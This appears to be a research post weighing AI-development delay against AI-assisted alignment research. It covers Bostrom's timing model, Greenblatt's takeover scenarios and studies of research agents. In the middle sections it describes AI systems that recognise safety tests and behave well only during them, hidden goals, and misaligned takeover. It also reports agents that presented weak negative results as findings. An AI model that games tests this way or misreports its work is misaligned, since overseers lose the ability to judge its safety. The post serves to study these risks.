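Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on research questions that have no benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them, a topic close to alignment research. The other was how to detect that a model for tabular data is receiving unfamiliar inputs. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running AI models, and separate credit for GPUs. The human researchers then graded the agents' papers as if reviewing them for a conference.

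They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering with only logistical help from humans, running hundreds of experiments and repairing broken computing environments. They had also proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Both finished with more than half of their credit for AI models unspent.

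The agents used AI reviewers, which identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but kept the same basic approach. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, produced nearly all the same failures.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders, who had answered the same questions themselves, knew they were reading AI-written work. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some. But the agents in their main runs used the same model as those in Anthropic's study, so the underlying model can't explain the gap between the two results. The most likely explanation is the task, since Anthropic's agents received a score after every attempt, while Kirgis and colleagues' agents had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to start over.

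In OpenAI's data on everyday research, agents also relied on people. Over roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The company counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the figure excludes the hardest to judge. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

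### The case for AI labour, and the time it takes to check

Reducing a measured failure is a different problem from knowing whether a more capable system is safe. A developer can train a model to resist known jailbreaks, then confirm the improvement on a benchmark within an hour. But the developer cannot directly test whether its next model would disable its safeguards if given the chance, because giving the model a real chance would be unsafe. The developer has to infer the answer from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and examination of the model's internals.

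The case for a large gain from AI labour depends on how much of the useful work is measurable. Agents can reduce known failures, write and debug code, and search for inputs that break a safeguard, all of which make current systems safer to use as research assistants. They also free people for questions that require judgment. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. AI reviewers might eventually do some of the judging too, although Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether theirs recognised quality or would have rejected anything.

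*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this approach could leave researchers confident that a dangerously misaligned system is safe. The paper distinguishes crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgment on them is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues believe that assessing a system's overall safety requires several tasks of this kind.

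Their argument applies even if the agents are not sabotaging the research. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that no person would, which reviewers may not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being evaluated that it is in a test. In most sciences a later experiment exposes such errors, but a developer that wrongly judges a system safe may deploy it before anyone runs that experiment.

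Bowkis and colleagues also worry about combining results that share a weakness. Suppose ten tests each have a 30% chance of missing a hidden goal. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about six in a million. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model recognises all ten as tests and behaves well throughout. The chance of missing the goal is then about 5%, and adding another hundred tests of the same kind would not lower it. Agents with the same training are more likely than a varied group of people to produce evidence with a shared flaw like this.

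Even where people can judge the work reliably, the time they need to check it limits the gain from AI labour. If human checking takes a share s of a project's time and AI makes everything else k times faster, the whole project becomes 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the project that is human checking | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Upper limit |
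|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 3.9 times | 4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

If checking is half of the project, speeding up the rest by 100 times rather than 10 raises the overall pace by only 9%. Doubling the number of qualified reviewers instead would raise the overall speed-up from 1.8 to 3.3 times, provided that they could divide the work between them. But a developer cannot train qualified reviewers in a few weeks, so in crunch time a month of delay may be the only way to get another month of their work.

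There is already some evidence of this in software, where The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Expert review of research is slow too. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because the grading took experts days. The table shows how much depends on the share of alignment research that consists of checking, but nobody has measured that share.

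If nobody knows how to tell whether a system has hidden goals, a three-month delay helps only to the extent that researchers use it to develop a reliable test. They should value AI labour highly if they expect the test to come from many quick experiments, but have less reason to if they expect it to require a new theory, at least with agents that give up on their best ideas within hours.

### Who gets the AI labour?

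AI labour also speeds up the work that makes systems dangerous, and Anthropic reports this effect on its own development in *When AI builds itself*. Capability research may benefit more than alignment research, because developers can usually measure whether a model has become more capable. Chen and colleagues also think alignment may improve more slowly than capability once the remaining failures can be observed only through long experiments.

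Suppose a dangerous system is 12 months away at the present pace, but AI labour doubles the speed of capability research and makes alignment research one and a half times as fast. The system arrives after six months. By then, alignment researchers have done nine months' worth of work at the old pace, instead of the 12 they would have done if neither field had used AI. To catch up, they would need a third more effort without diminishing returns, or 78% more if diminishing returns are as strong as λ = 0.5.

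We do not know whether anything like this is happening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) observes that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, or whether oversight can keep pace, and proposes measures that would. Almost all the evidence comes from company releases, which *When AI Builds AI*, a report from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls patchy and voluntary.

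The post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* tried to estimate that share from public data, but a commenter objected that leading companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. Counting published papers would therefore make the safety share look too large.

The best available figure for safety's share of AI research covers one company for about a week. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. AI-driven research and development used about 12%, but the report does not give safety's share of that. OpenAI's September account of its agents does not separate safety from capabilities either. In August the company said that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according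 to *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That overhead comes from watching AI systems at work, so it is little guide to the share for alignment research. No developer appears to have published how it divides AI labour, as opposed to computing power, between safety and capabilities.

If 6% is typical, a developer could double the computing power for safety by taking about 6% of what the rest of its research uses. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) argues that companies should go further and commit a quarter of their computing power to safety before models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 169. A 25% share of Anthropic's research computing would be about four times the July figure and would leave a fifth less for everything else. ptd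 bases the 25% on safety spending at nuclear plants, which is a weak guide to what AI needs, and concedes that even this share would not be enough.

The extra computing power could also come from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. Only the second delays new capabilities, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In the model's baseline, early safety research using computing power taken from customers lowers a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Cutting capability research as well lowers either result by no more than one further percentage point under the best rule that Gan tested.

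On those numbers, nearly all the benefit comes from added research rather than delay. But the numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how computing power turns into safety knowledge. If people take months to check what the agents produce, the extra computing power would reduce the risk less, and delay would be more valuable.

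## When is delay worth most, and how long should it last?

### Why a late month is worth more

If a developer can take only one three-month pause, the arguments in *Slowing AI* and by Larsen and colleagues favour taking it late, when researchers have more AI labour, a clearer view of the threats and a real system to make safer. Companies and governments may also be more ready to act on the findings by then.

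Each person may still accomplish less in the last months before transformative AI, because many more people will be trying to influence AI then and events may move too fast for a parliament or a company board to keep up. That is a reason to start policy work early, but it doesn't reduce the value of the extra late months that this work might gain.

Timing matters most when a company spends its lead on a pause, because it can use that lead only once. If a developer six months ahead of its nearest rival pauses for six months while its systems are still harmless, its researchers can learn only what weak models can teach them, and it has no lead left when it builds a near-dangerous one. By contrast, *Slowing AI* expects a policy that slows AI today to make similar policies more likely later, so a government that acts early does not use up its chance to act again.

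An early slowdown can also shorten crunch time. Suppose a six-month ban on the largest training runs stops the leader but lets a rival catch up. The world gains six months while AI is still fairly weak. When the ban ends, the two are level, and neither can pause without falling behind. If the leader would otherwise have used its lead for safety work just before deployment, the ban has moved those six months to a time when they are worth less. A measure that slows all developers equally avoids this problem.

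A developer that saves its lead for the end may still gain little time from it. In a later essay on capability restraint, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, points out that using up a lead provides only as much time as the lead itself. That lead may be very short if every company is racing, including those that hope to get ahead so they can slow down later.

### What waiting costs in lives

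These arguments favour late months but don't establish how many to take. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates an answer from the standpoint of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a well-aligned superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. During each month of waiting, people die whom superintelligence might have saved, but researchers gain time to lower the chance that the launch kills everyone. He compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but may also die of the disease while waiting for a better surgeon.

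The simplest version of the model offers only two options, to launch now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes 1,400 years, which is how long people would live on average if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The famous-looking 97% therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed cure for ageing, and it leaves out the option of launching later.

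A second version adds that option. The risk that a launch kills everyone now falls by a fixed percentage each year, as safety work advances. Bostrom's formula for the best launch time amounts to a simple rule:

wait while p > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here p is the current risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The speed of safety progress is r, which is about 0.105 if the risk falls by 10% a year. Waiting a little longer makes a failed launch less likely, but some people die in the meantime whom a successful launch would have saved. The rule gives the risk at which these two effects balance.

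The next table applies the model to a starting risk of 50%. The waits come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the other two columns follow from its formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% | 64% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% | 88% |
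| 99% | 11.9 months | 0.5% | 97% |

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. At 1% a year, waiting a year lowers the risk by only half a percentage point, while 2.5% of people die. At 99% a year, researchers remove almost all of the risk within a year, so there is little reason to wait longer. A long wait is best only when progress is slow enough to take years but fast enough to be worth the deaths, and the starting risk is high. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about eight months.

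The last column is also relevant to the choice between delay and research. If the risk falls by only 10% a year, no length of delay gives a person alive today more than a 64% chance of reaching a successful launch. If researchers can make it fall by 50% a year, the best achievable chance rises to 88%, and the delay needed is less than half as long.

Bostrom then changes his assumptions about what people value. He discounts future years of life by 3% annually and assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now. He also gives each extra year less value than the one before, since few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. The table shows the best wait as he adds these assumptions one at a time, again for a starting risk of 50%.

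| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding a 3% discount | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Adding a better life after launch | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Adding a lower value for each extra year | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The model recommends a delay of three to four years when alignment research lowers the risk quickly, whatever people value. If research lowers the risk by only about 1% a year, the recommendation switches back and forth between launching at once and waiting 29 years, depending on the discount rate and on guesses about how good life could be. The model therefore offers almost no guidance to people who expect such slow progress.

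### The burst of progress after AGI arrives

So far the model lets a developer launch at any time, and safety work always advances at the same speed. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more detailed version. Phase 1 lasts until AGI is technically ready to deploy. During it, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know exactly which designs will matter. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between that moment and full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" at its start, because researchers can finally work on the real system and use its abilities to speed up their own work. The gains then shrink as they solve the easier problems, so he divides Phase 2 into four parts:

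- Phase 2a lasts weeks or months and brings very rapid progress. Researchers can look for failures while they slowly raise the system's capabilities, and can build oversight into the actual model.
- Phase 2b lasts about a year. Progress is still fast, but the most obvious improvements are already in place.
- Phase 2c lasts several years, with progress back at roughly its Phase 1 speed.
- Phase 2d has no end. Progress is very slow and depends on basic research or entirely new kinds of AI system.

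The earlier rule shows why this pattern leads to a short pause. The lengths and speeds in the next table are illustrative, and its last column gives the risk below which waiting longer isn't worthwhile.

| Part of the pause | Length | Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 3 months | 70% | 2% |
| 2b | 1 year | 25% | 8% |
| 2c | 5 years | 5% | 32% |
| 2d | No end | 2% | 54% |

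A system that starts with a 20% risk has a 15% risk after three months and an 11% risk after fifteen. Until then, the risk is above the limit, so the developer keeps waiting. Then progress slows, the limit rises to 32%, and the developer launches. If the risk starts at 50%, the pause also ends after fifteen months, with the risk at 28%. In both cases, the developer launches because research has slowed, even though the system is still very dangerous by any ordinary standard.

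The first three months of delay lower the 20% risk by about five percentage points, and the following year lowers it by about four more. A developer with a lead of only three months can therefore get more than half the benefit of a fifteen-month pause if it saves that lead until just before transformative AI.

Bostrom's own calculations, which include discounting and risk aversion, also often favour pauses of months or a few years. When he lets the decision-maker choose the length of Phase 1 too, the best plan is often to shorten it, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case where AGI would normally arrive after five years, the best launch date is 1.3 years away. Shortening Phase 1 brings forward the rapid progress of Phase 2a, so people spend fewer years exposed to ordinary causes of death.

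This result, if correct, is a reason to be wary of spending money on an early slowdown, but a much weaker reason to speed up. The calculation assumes that if AGI came sooner, everything else would be the same, including developers' leads over one another and the institutions in place. But a race could leave the leading developers level with each other and unable to pause. Bostrom thinks the length of Phase 1 is hard to change because it depends largely on technical difficulty and competition. He thinks small changes to the later pause probably matter more.

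The best length for a pause also depends on what else changes during it. Systems close to AGI could help people make biological weapons or raise the risk of a major war, which would make each month of waiting more dangerous. In Bostrom's calculations, doubling the death rate during Phase 2 shortens the best pause only modestly. Better medicine lengthens it. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, most could expect to survive a 50-year wait, and it might make sense to spend those years reducing AI risk to a minimal level.

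### From a fixed date to a rule

A developer that pauses will also learn how dangerous its system is. Bostrom models this by adding safety tests to Phase 2. When AGI becomes ready to deploy, the chance that launching it would cause a catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. The developer considers all seven equally likely. Safety work then lowers the risk at the speeds of phases 2a to 2d. Each time the risk has fallen by another 20%, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

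The developer uses each result to update its estimate. Before any safety work, the average of the seven risks is 50%, so at the first test the average is 40%. A pass makes the safer possibilities more likely, and a failure does the reverse. Applying Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, gives these estimates of the current risk:

| | Without tests | Every test passed | Every test failed |
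|---|---|---|---|
| After the first 20% cut | 40% | 24% | 64% |
| After the second 20% cut | 32% | 13% | 56% |

After two tests, the developer could be looking at a risk of 13% or 56% on the same date and after the same amount of work. No launch date chosen in advance would suit both cases. Suppose progress has by now slowed to 5% a year, so that the limit from the earlier table is 32%. The developer should launch if the system has passed both tests and continue working if it has failed both. (The possibility of learning more from further tests is an extra reason to wait, which the simple limit leaves out.)

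The best choice is therefore a policy that states what to do after each possible set of test results. In Bostrom's calculations, such a policy typically leads to a launch within a year or two, or later if the system started out very dangerous. Compared with a fixed pause, testing sometimes brings the launch forward and sometimes lowers the risk at launch. The overall gain looks small in percentage terms, partly, he says, because the tests are infrequent and crude. They can separate a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

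The tests also become rarer as the pause goes on. When the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70%, safety work takes about ten weeks to cut it by another 20%. At 5% a year, the same cut takes more than four years. So in the model, most of the evidence and most of the progress come in the same early months.

Real tests may be less informative than those in the model. The model treats each result as independent, so a system with a 76% risk is unlikely to pass five times in a row. But a system that recognises tests and behaves well during them could pass every time. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this kind of shared flaw.

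Bostrom stresses that testing has value only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on what they learn. A developer can prepare to act on the results by deciding before the pause which ones would extend it and which would end it. Otherwise, both those who want to launch and those who want to wait may dismiss results they dislike by arguing that the test was bad.

### Counting civilisation as well as people

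Binder's earlier model (2021), which Bostrom summarises in a footnote, has a similar structure but ignores the deaths of individuals. The only drawback of waiting it counts is the chance that something other than AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. The best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting equals that background risk. For example, if another year of work would raise the probability of a successful launch from 90% to 90.9%, the proportional gain is 1%, so waiting the year is worthwhile if the background risk is below 1% a year.

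The best delay is much longer when the aim is to protect civilisation rather than individual people. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, while the background risk of extinction is 0.1% a year. Under Binder's condition, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. With the same starting risk and speed of progress, Bostrom's first timing model gives a delay of 9.4 years and a 19% risk at launch.

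Governments and companies may also believe they face a higher background risk than humanity as a whole does. A government that puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year would launch at an AI risk of about 9%, long before this would be best for the world. If alignment research then cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would launch at once. The research would do harm only if the government would otherwise have waited until the risk was below 8%, for instance because other countries had time to persuade it to wait. Funders of research that rivals can use should at least consider whether any rival is close to such a threshold.

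Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress can lower the total risk of a man-made catastrophe, because civilisation spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. A richer society is also willing to give up more for safety, so the risk may rise at first and then fall. But their result concerns an acceleration that affects all sectors equally, and they make an exception where acceleration itself adds to the risk. Pausing AI capabilities while safety research continues doesn't slow all sectors equally, so their argument is only indirect evidence against such a pause.

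A developer or government that is considering one more year of delay does not need a full timing model. It can compare what the year would achieve with what it would cost. Carlsmith recognises a cost to people who are alive now and another to civilisation's long-term security, both of which safe superintelligence could benefit. Rough numbers for the two costs give a break-even point:

- For people alive now, 170,000 deaths a day in a population of about 8.2 billion come to roughly 0.75% a year. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of these deaths, a year of delay pays when it lowers the risk that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points.
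- For civilisation, with a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, a year of delay pays when it lowers the AI risk by more than about 0.1 points.

Both thresholds are slightly lower when the AI risk is high, because a failed launch would save nobody. For a three-month pause, they are about 0.19 and 0.025 points. In the earlier invented example, a three-month pause lowered the average risk by 2.3 points, more than ten times the stricter threshold.

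On these numbers, people with quite different values should often agree about delay. If the AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the next year of delay lowers it by two percentage points, which is enough for someone who cares only about people alive today. The two standards conflict only when a year of delay lowers the risk by between 0.1 and 0.75 points, as it would once the risk had fallen to 5% and was dropping by a tenth a year. Above that range, the strongest objections to delay must rest on other grounds, such as its effect on a developer's lead or whether anyone can bring it about. Carlsmith similarly thinks that the case for an ideal form of restraint is quite strong despite the benefits it postpones, and that the hard questions are about how restraint would work in practice.

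### How far to trust the answers

The death rate in Bostrom's model is too high for short pauses. A constant 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but the current rate is closer to 0.75%, because most people alive today will die decades from now. In the four-part example above, using the lower rate reduces the launch limit in Phase 2c from 32% to about 12%. If the risk starts at 20%, the pause still ends after fifteen months, though only just. If it starts at 50%, the pause grows from fifteen months to more than six years, and the risk at launch falls from 28% to 21%. The case for very short pauses is therefore weaker than it appears in the model, at least when the starting risk is high.

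The best length for the pause also depends on the assumed burst of progress. If there is no burst and the risk falls by 5% a year throughout, the best choice is no longer a pause of a year or so for a developer facing a 20% or 50% risk. With Bostrom's death rate, the first should launch at once, and the second should wait almost nine years.

There is good reason to expect some burst of progress, since researchers will have a real system to study and AI agents already reduce measurable failures quickly. But nobody has observed such a burst at this level of capability. It could be small if the developer has to lock the system away, or if the remaining problem is to detect hidden goals and no reliable method exists. Close study could also reveal that the system is more dangerous than anyone thought, which would be useful to know but would lengthen the pause.

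Critics have objected most strongly to counting only people who are alive now. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström is surprised that Bostrom does this, because Bostrom's earlier work helped establish the idea that future generations matter enormously. Häggström also complains that the paper counts how well people's lives go but ignores most of what they want, including that humanity should continue. He expects that if an average person were offered a thousand-year life in return for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030, they would think the question was mad.

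Häggström cites no survey for this, and answers might vary a lot between a healthy parent and a patient with months to live. Bostrom makes the related point that people who are old, sick or poor have more to gain from an early launch. But when he considers what people want for others, he includes only others who are already alive. He assumes that old people's concern for their grandchildren and young people's concern for their grandparents roughly cancel out. No opposing concern offsets a wish for humanity to survive, so including that wish can only lengthen the optimal delay.

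Even a small concern for future generations changes the results. One reader of the paper reprogrammed the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for all later generations. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, this assumption lengthens the wait from 9.4 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. The same reader observed that the model gives the same score to a 20% chance that everyone dies and to the certain death of 20% of the population, which humanity would survive.

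Bostrom states that he is examining only one moral perspective. He told readers online that he did not consider it the correct view all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more complex judgment. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to treating all future people equally. A defender added that most people care chiefly about themselves, their families and their friends. These replies justify giving some weight to deaths during a pause, but not ignoring what extinction would destroy beyond the lives it ends. Critics pointed out that governments already plan decades ahead for climate change and nuclear waste.

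Häggström also argues that nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, an issue the paper does not discuss. That standard would probably mean a longer delay than any of the calculations do, although people who are dying have not consented to a long pause either. His other objection is that Bostrom can always say he only did a calculation, while policymakers read it as advice to hurry. This objection has some force, because Bostrom disclaims any policy recommendation and then offers a motto that reads like one.

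Readers pointed out two further omissions. The worst outcome in the model is death, but a superintelligence that is badly designed or serves a few powerful people could leave survivors with lives worse than death. Including such outcomes would favour waiting. The model also treats a medical breakthrough without superintelligence as a special case and does not estimate how likely one is over the next few decades. If ordinary research has a good chance of extending lives, people lose less by waiting. In his replies, the author agreed that faster progress in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait, but noted that progress has so far been slow. He saw the chance that AI could help as another reason to pause late.

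In all of these models, someone can also start and stop a pause at will. To time a pause to the burst, a developer has to notice that Phase 2 has begun. Phase 2a may last only weeks, while METR's judgment on Anthropic's July models took almost four months to appear.

Ending a delay may be just as hard. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that people could postpone the launch again each time the date arrived. The reader who reprogrammed the model was wrong to think that recalculating each year might always lead it to advise waiting three more years. Each new calculation would again count only the people then alive, but the risk would be lower and the remaining wait shorter. Real decision-makers may not follow the calculation, however. Young and healthy people have more reason to wait than the old and sick, and if the young and healthy are always in charge,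 they may always find another delay attractive.

In the fifteen-month example, with a starting risk of 20%, the pause raises the chance of living to see a successful launch from 80% to 86%. For someone who counts only the living, launching at once is better if there is more than about a 7% chance that the pause never ends. With a starting risk of 50%, the pause is worthwhile up to about a 29% chance that it becomes permanent. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival can accept a much higher chance of a permanent pause, because it leaves humanity exposed only to the background risk.

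## What do researchers' risk estimates say about time and effort?

A timing model needs a starting risk and a rate at which safety work lowers it. Nobody can measure either, but some researchers have published guesses. The most useful ones compare takeover risk, the probability that misaligned AI systems permanently take control from humanity, across futures with different amounts of time and research effort.

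### Greenblatt's five scenarios

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible futures by how much political will there is to deal with that risk. His scenarios with less political will also have less time for safety work.

| Scenario | Who acts | Time for safety work | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
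| A | Governments, in strong international cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive investment in safety while capabilities rise slowly |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years | A focused safety programme |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months, taken from its lead | The company works on misalignment and prepares a quick handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little, if any | A few people with limited computing power |
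| E | Almost nobody | Little, if any | Almost none |

A handoff is when people entrust further alignment work and key decisions to AI systems. In scenario C, the handoff could be "janky" because the company has only months to prepare.

Greenblatt puts takeover risk at 7% in scenario A and 75% in scenario E, a difference of 68 percentage points. Four steps lead from the worst scenario to the best:

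- From E to D, a few people inside a company start to work on the risk. They try to get useful safety research out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a plausibly safe handoff, but the company hardly changes its schedule.
- From D to C, the company's leaders join in. Research effort changes most at this step, from a small team to much of the leading company. The company also gives up two to nine months of its lead.
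- From C to B, the US government secures more time. The gain is anywhere from three months to almost three years, depending on which ends of the two ranges one compares.
- From B to A, international cooperation adds seven to nine years, which is the largest change in time.

The steps are closer in size when measured as ratios. Using the midpoint of each range, B has about 4.4 times as much time as C, and A has five times as much as B. Suppose the step from D to C raises research effort fiftyfold. Under the earlier formula, progress = A × L^λ × T, research would then be about seven times as fast if λ = 0.5, and about three times as fast if λ = 0.3.

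### Time and effort change together

A developer choosing between delay and research needs to know the effect of changing each one alone. The scenarios don't isolate these effects, as a comparison of C and D shows.

| | Little or no extra time | About six months |
|---|---|---|
| Small team | Scenario D | No scenario |
| Much of the company | No scenario | Scenario C |

Suppose C is 20 points safer than D. The extra staff and computing power might account for 15 of those points and the extra months for five, or the other way round. If research and delay cost the same, a developer should prioritize research in the first case and delay in the second, but Greenblatt's figures for C and D would be identical in both.

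A government with the political will to hold developers back for years can probably also make them guard their models against theft and disclose failed tests. If cooperative worlds are better run in every respect, the gap between A and E would overstate what the extra time achieves. But governments may be most likely to agree on a ten-year slowdown after a frightening accident, which could be a sign that alignment is unusually hard. In that case, the gap would understate the effect of the extra time.

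The 68-point gap between Greenblatt's two figures still supports a rough conclusion about very long delays. For someone who counts only people alive today, a year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by at least about 0.75 points, so a ten-year delay must lower it by about 7.5. If Greenblatt's figures are right, ten years would be worthwhile even if the added time accounted for only about a ninth of the gap. This is an average over the decade, and the last years could still not be worthwhile because little risk would be left to remove.

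### Why he favours work on C and D

Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly try to improve scenarios C and D, even though A is by far the safest. Total takeover risk is a sum over the scenarios:

takeover risk = Σ P(scenario) × P(takeover given that scenario)

People can lower this sum by making a scenario safer or by making a safer scenario more likely. The value of making a scenario safer depends on how likely the scenario is and how much people can reduce its risk.

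Scenario A leaves little to gain from the first kind of work. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discusses a ten-year plan he wrote with Greenblatt and others. They put the chance of something like it at 5 to 20%. If scenario A has the same chance and a 7% risk, eliminating all of that risk would lower total risk by only 0.35 to 1.4 percentage points. If, to use invented numbers, scenario D is 30% likely and better preparation lowers its risk by five points, total risk would fall by 1.5 points, which is more than eliminating all the risk in scenario A would achieve.

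A small team is also easier to change, because ten more people would double a team of ten but add only 1% to a programme of a thousand. Greenblatt therefore stresses the role of company staff and leaders.

This argument doesn't count against campaigning for scenario A. Moving one percentage point of probability from E to A would lower the total by 0.68 points, about twice the reduction from perfect work inside A if A is 5% likely. But few campaigns could move the world from almost no effort (E) to full international cooperation (A). A successful campaign would more often move it from D to C, or from C to B, for a smaller gain. Greenblatt advises building political will in scenario E.

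Work on scenario D is almost all research, but in scenario C the company also has to use its lead to delay, so his preference for C and D doesn't mean he favors research over delay.

A later plan by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, one of the authors of the 2022 proposal to buy time, describes how a company might do this. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, another writer's summary, notes that the two regard the plan as a very rough draft. They assume a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months, whose leaders are willing to slow down for several months. The company goes through four phases:

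1. It prepares while its AI systems are still too weak to be an extreme danger or to speed up safety work greatly. This phase ends when AI makes the labour in AI research about three times as productive.
2. It limits the danger from stronger systems and gets as much useful safety work out of them as it can.
3. It pauses when its systems are capable enough, in principle, to take over AI research and continuing safety work. During the pause it tries to make them trustworthy enough for a handoff.
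4. After the handoff, the AI systems manage further development.

The company spends most of its lead in the third phase but saves some so that the AI systems can proceed carefully afterwards. A company with an unusually large lead could pause earlier and still have enough time to prepare the handoff. The company might lose control of its systems before they reach that level, but Greenblatt and Larsen would probably accept some of this risk, because an earlier pause would leave less time to make the handoff safe.

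They also consider building even stronger systems before the handoff to speed up the research, but doubt that this would help, because people would have to hold those systems back until they understood the results well enough to check them. If so, more AI labour cannot replace time at that stage.

They think misaligned AI takeover is "arguably the most likely outcome" of this plan, even with a responsible leader. They blame the limited resources available for safety, and expect most companies to behave less reasonably than the plan recommends.

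### A guess about research effort

In an online discussion about handing alignment work to AI systems, one participant guessed that a very large programme of ordinary machine learning research could cut takeover risk from 50% to 5%. "Ordinary" here means the kind of experimental safety research people already do, without a deep theory of how minds work.

The guess was conditional on people doing a huge amount of this research, doing it very well, and doing it when powerful AI systems exist to experiment on. Some conceptual work would also be necessary. The same participant called the total reduction in risk unclear but probably substantial.

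Cutting the risk from 50% to 5% removes 90% of it, and going from scenario E to scenario A removes 91%. If both guesses were right, excellent research at the right time would reduce the risk by about the same proportion as a decade of delay, international cooperation and extensive safety investment combined. But "huge amounts" of research take time as well as effort. A company with two weeks left could not do that much, so the guess about research doesn't show how much research would reduce the risk without delay.

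Another participant thought a 90% reduction could not be right, because the methods would tend to succeed or fail together. If four independent methods each remove 44% of the remaining risk, together they lower it from 50% to about 5%. If there is also a 20% chance that all four fail for the same reason, the final risk is about 14%. Mistakes in controlling the AI systems used for the research would raise it further.

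The critic also asked why funders shouldn't immediately offer a billion dollars for ordinary research if it was so valuable. The reply was that some of this research could and should start early, but much of it needs stronger AI systems, and the work is hard to check or expand quickly. The 45-point reduction is therefore an estimate of what effort could do in crunch time, and is weak evidence of what a research grant could do years earlier.

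### The AI Futures Project's ten years

The plan that Kokotajlo and Greenblatt wrote with four colleagues is also called Plan A. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, published it in July 2026 as *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040, about ten years later than it otherwise would. The authors recommend the plan but don't expect governments to carry it out.

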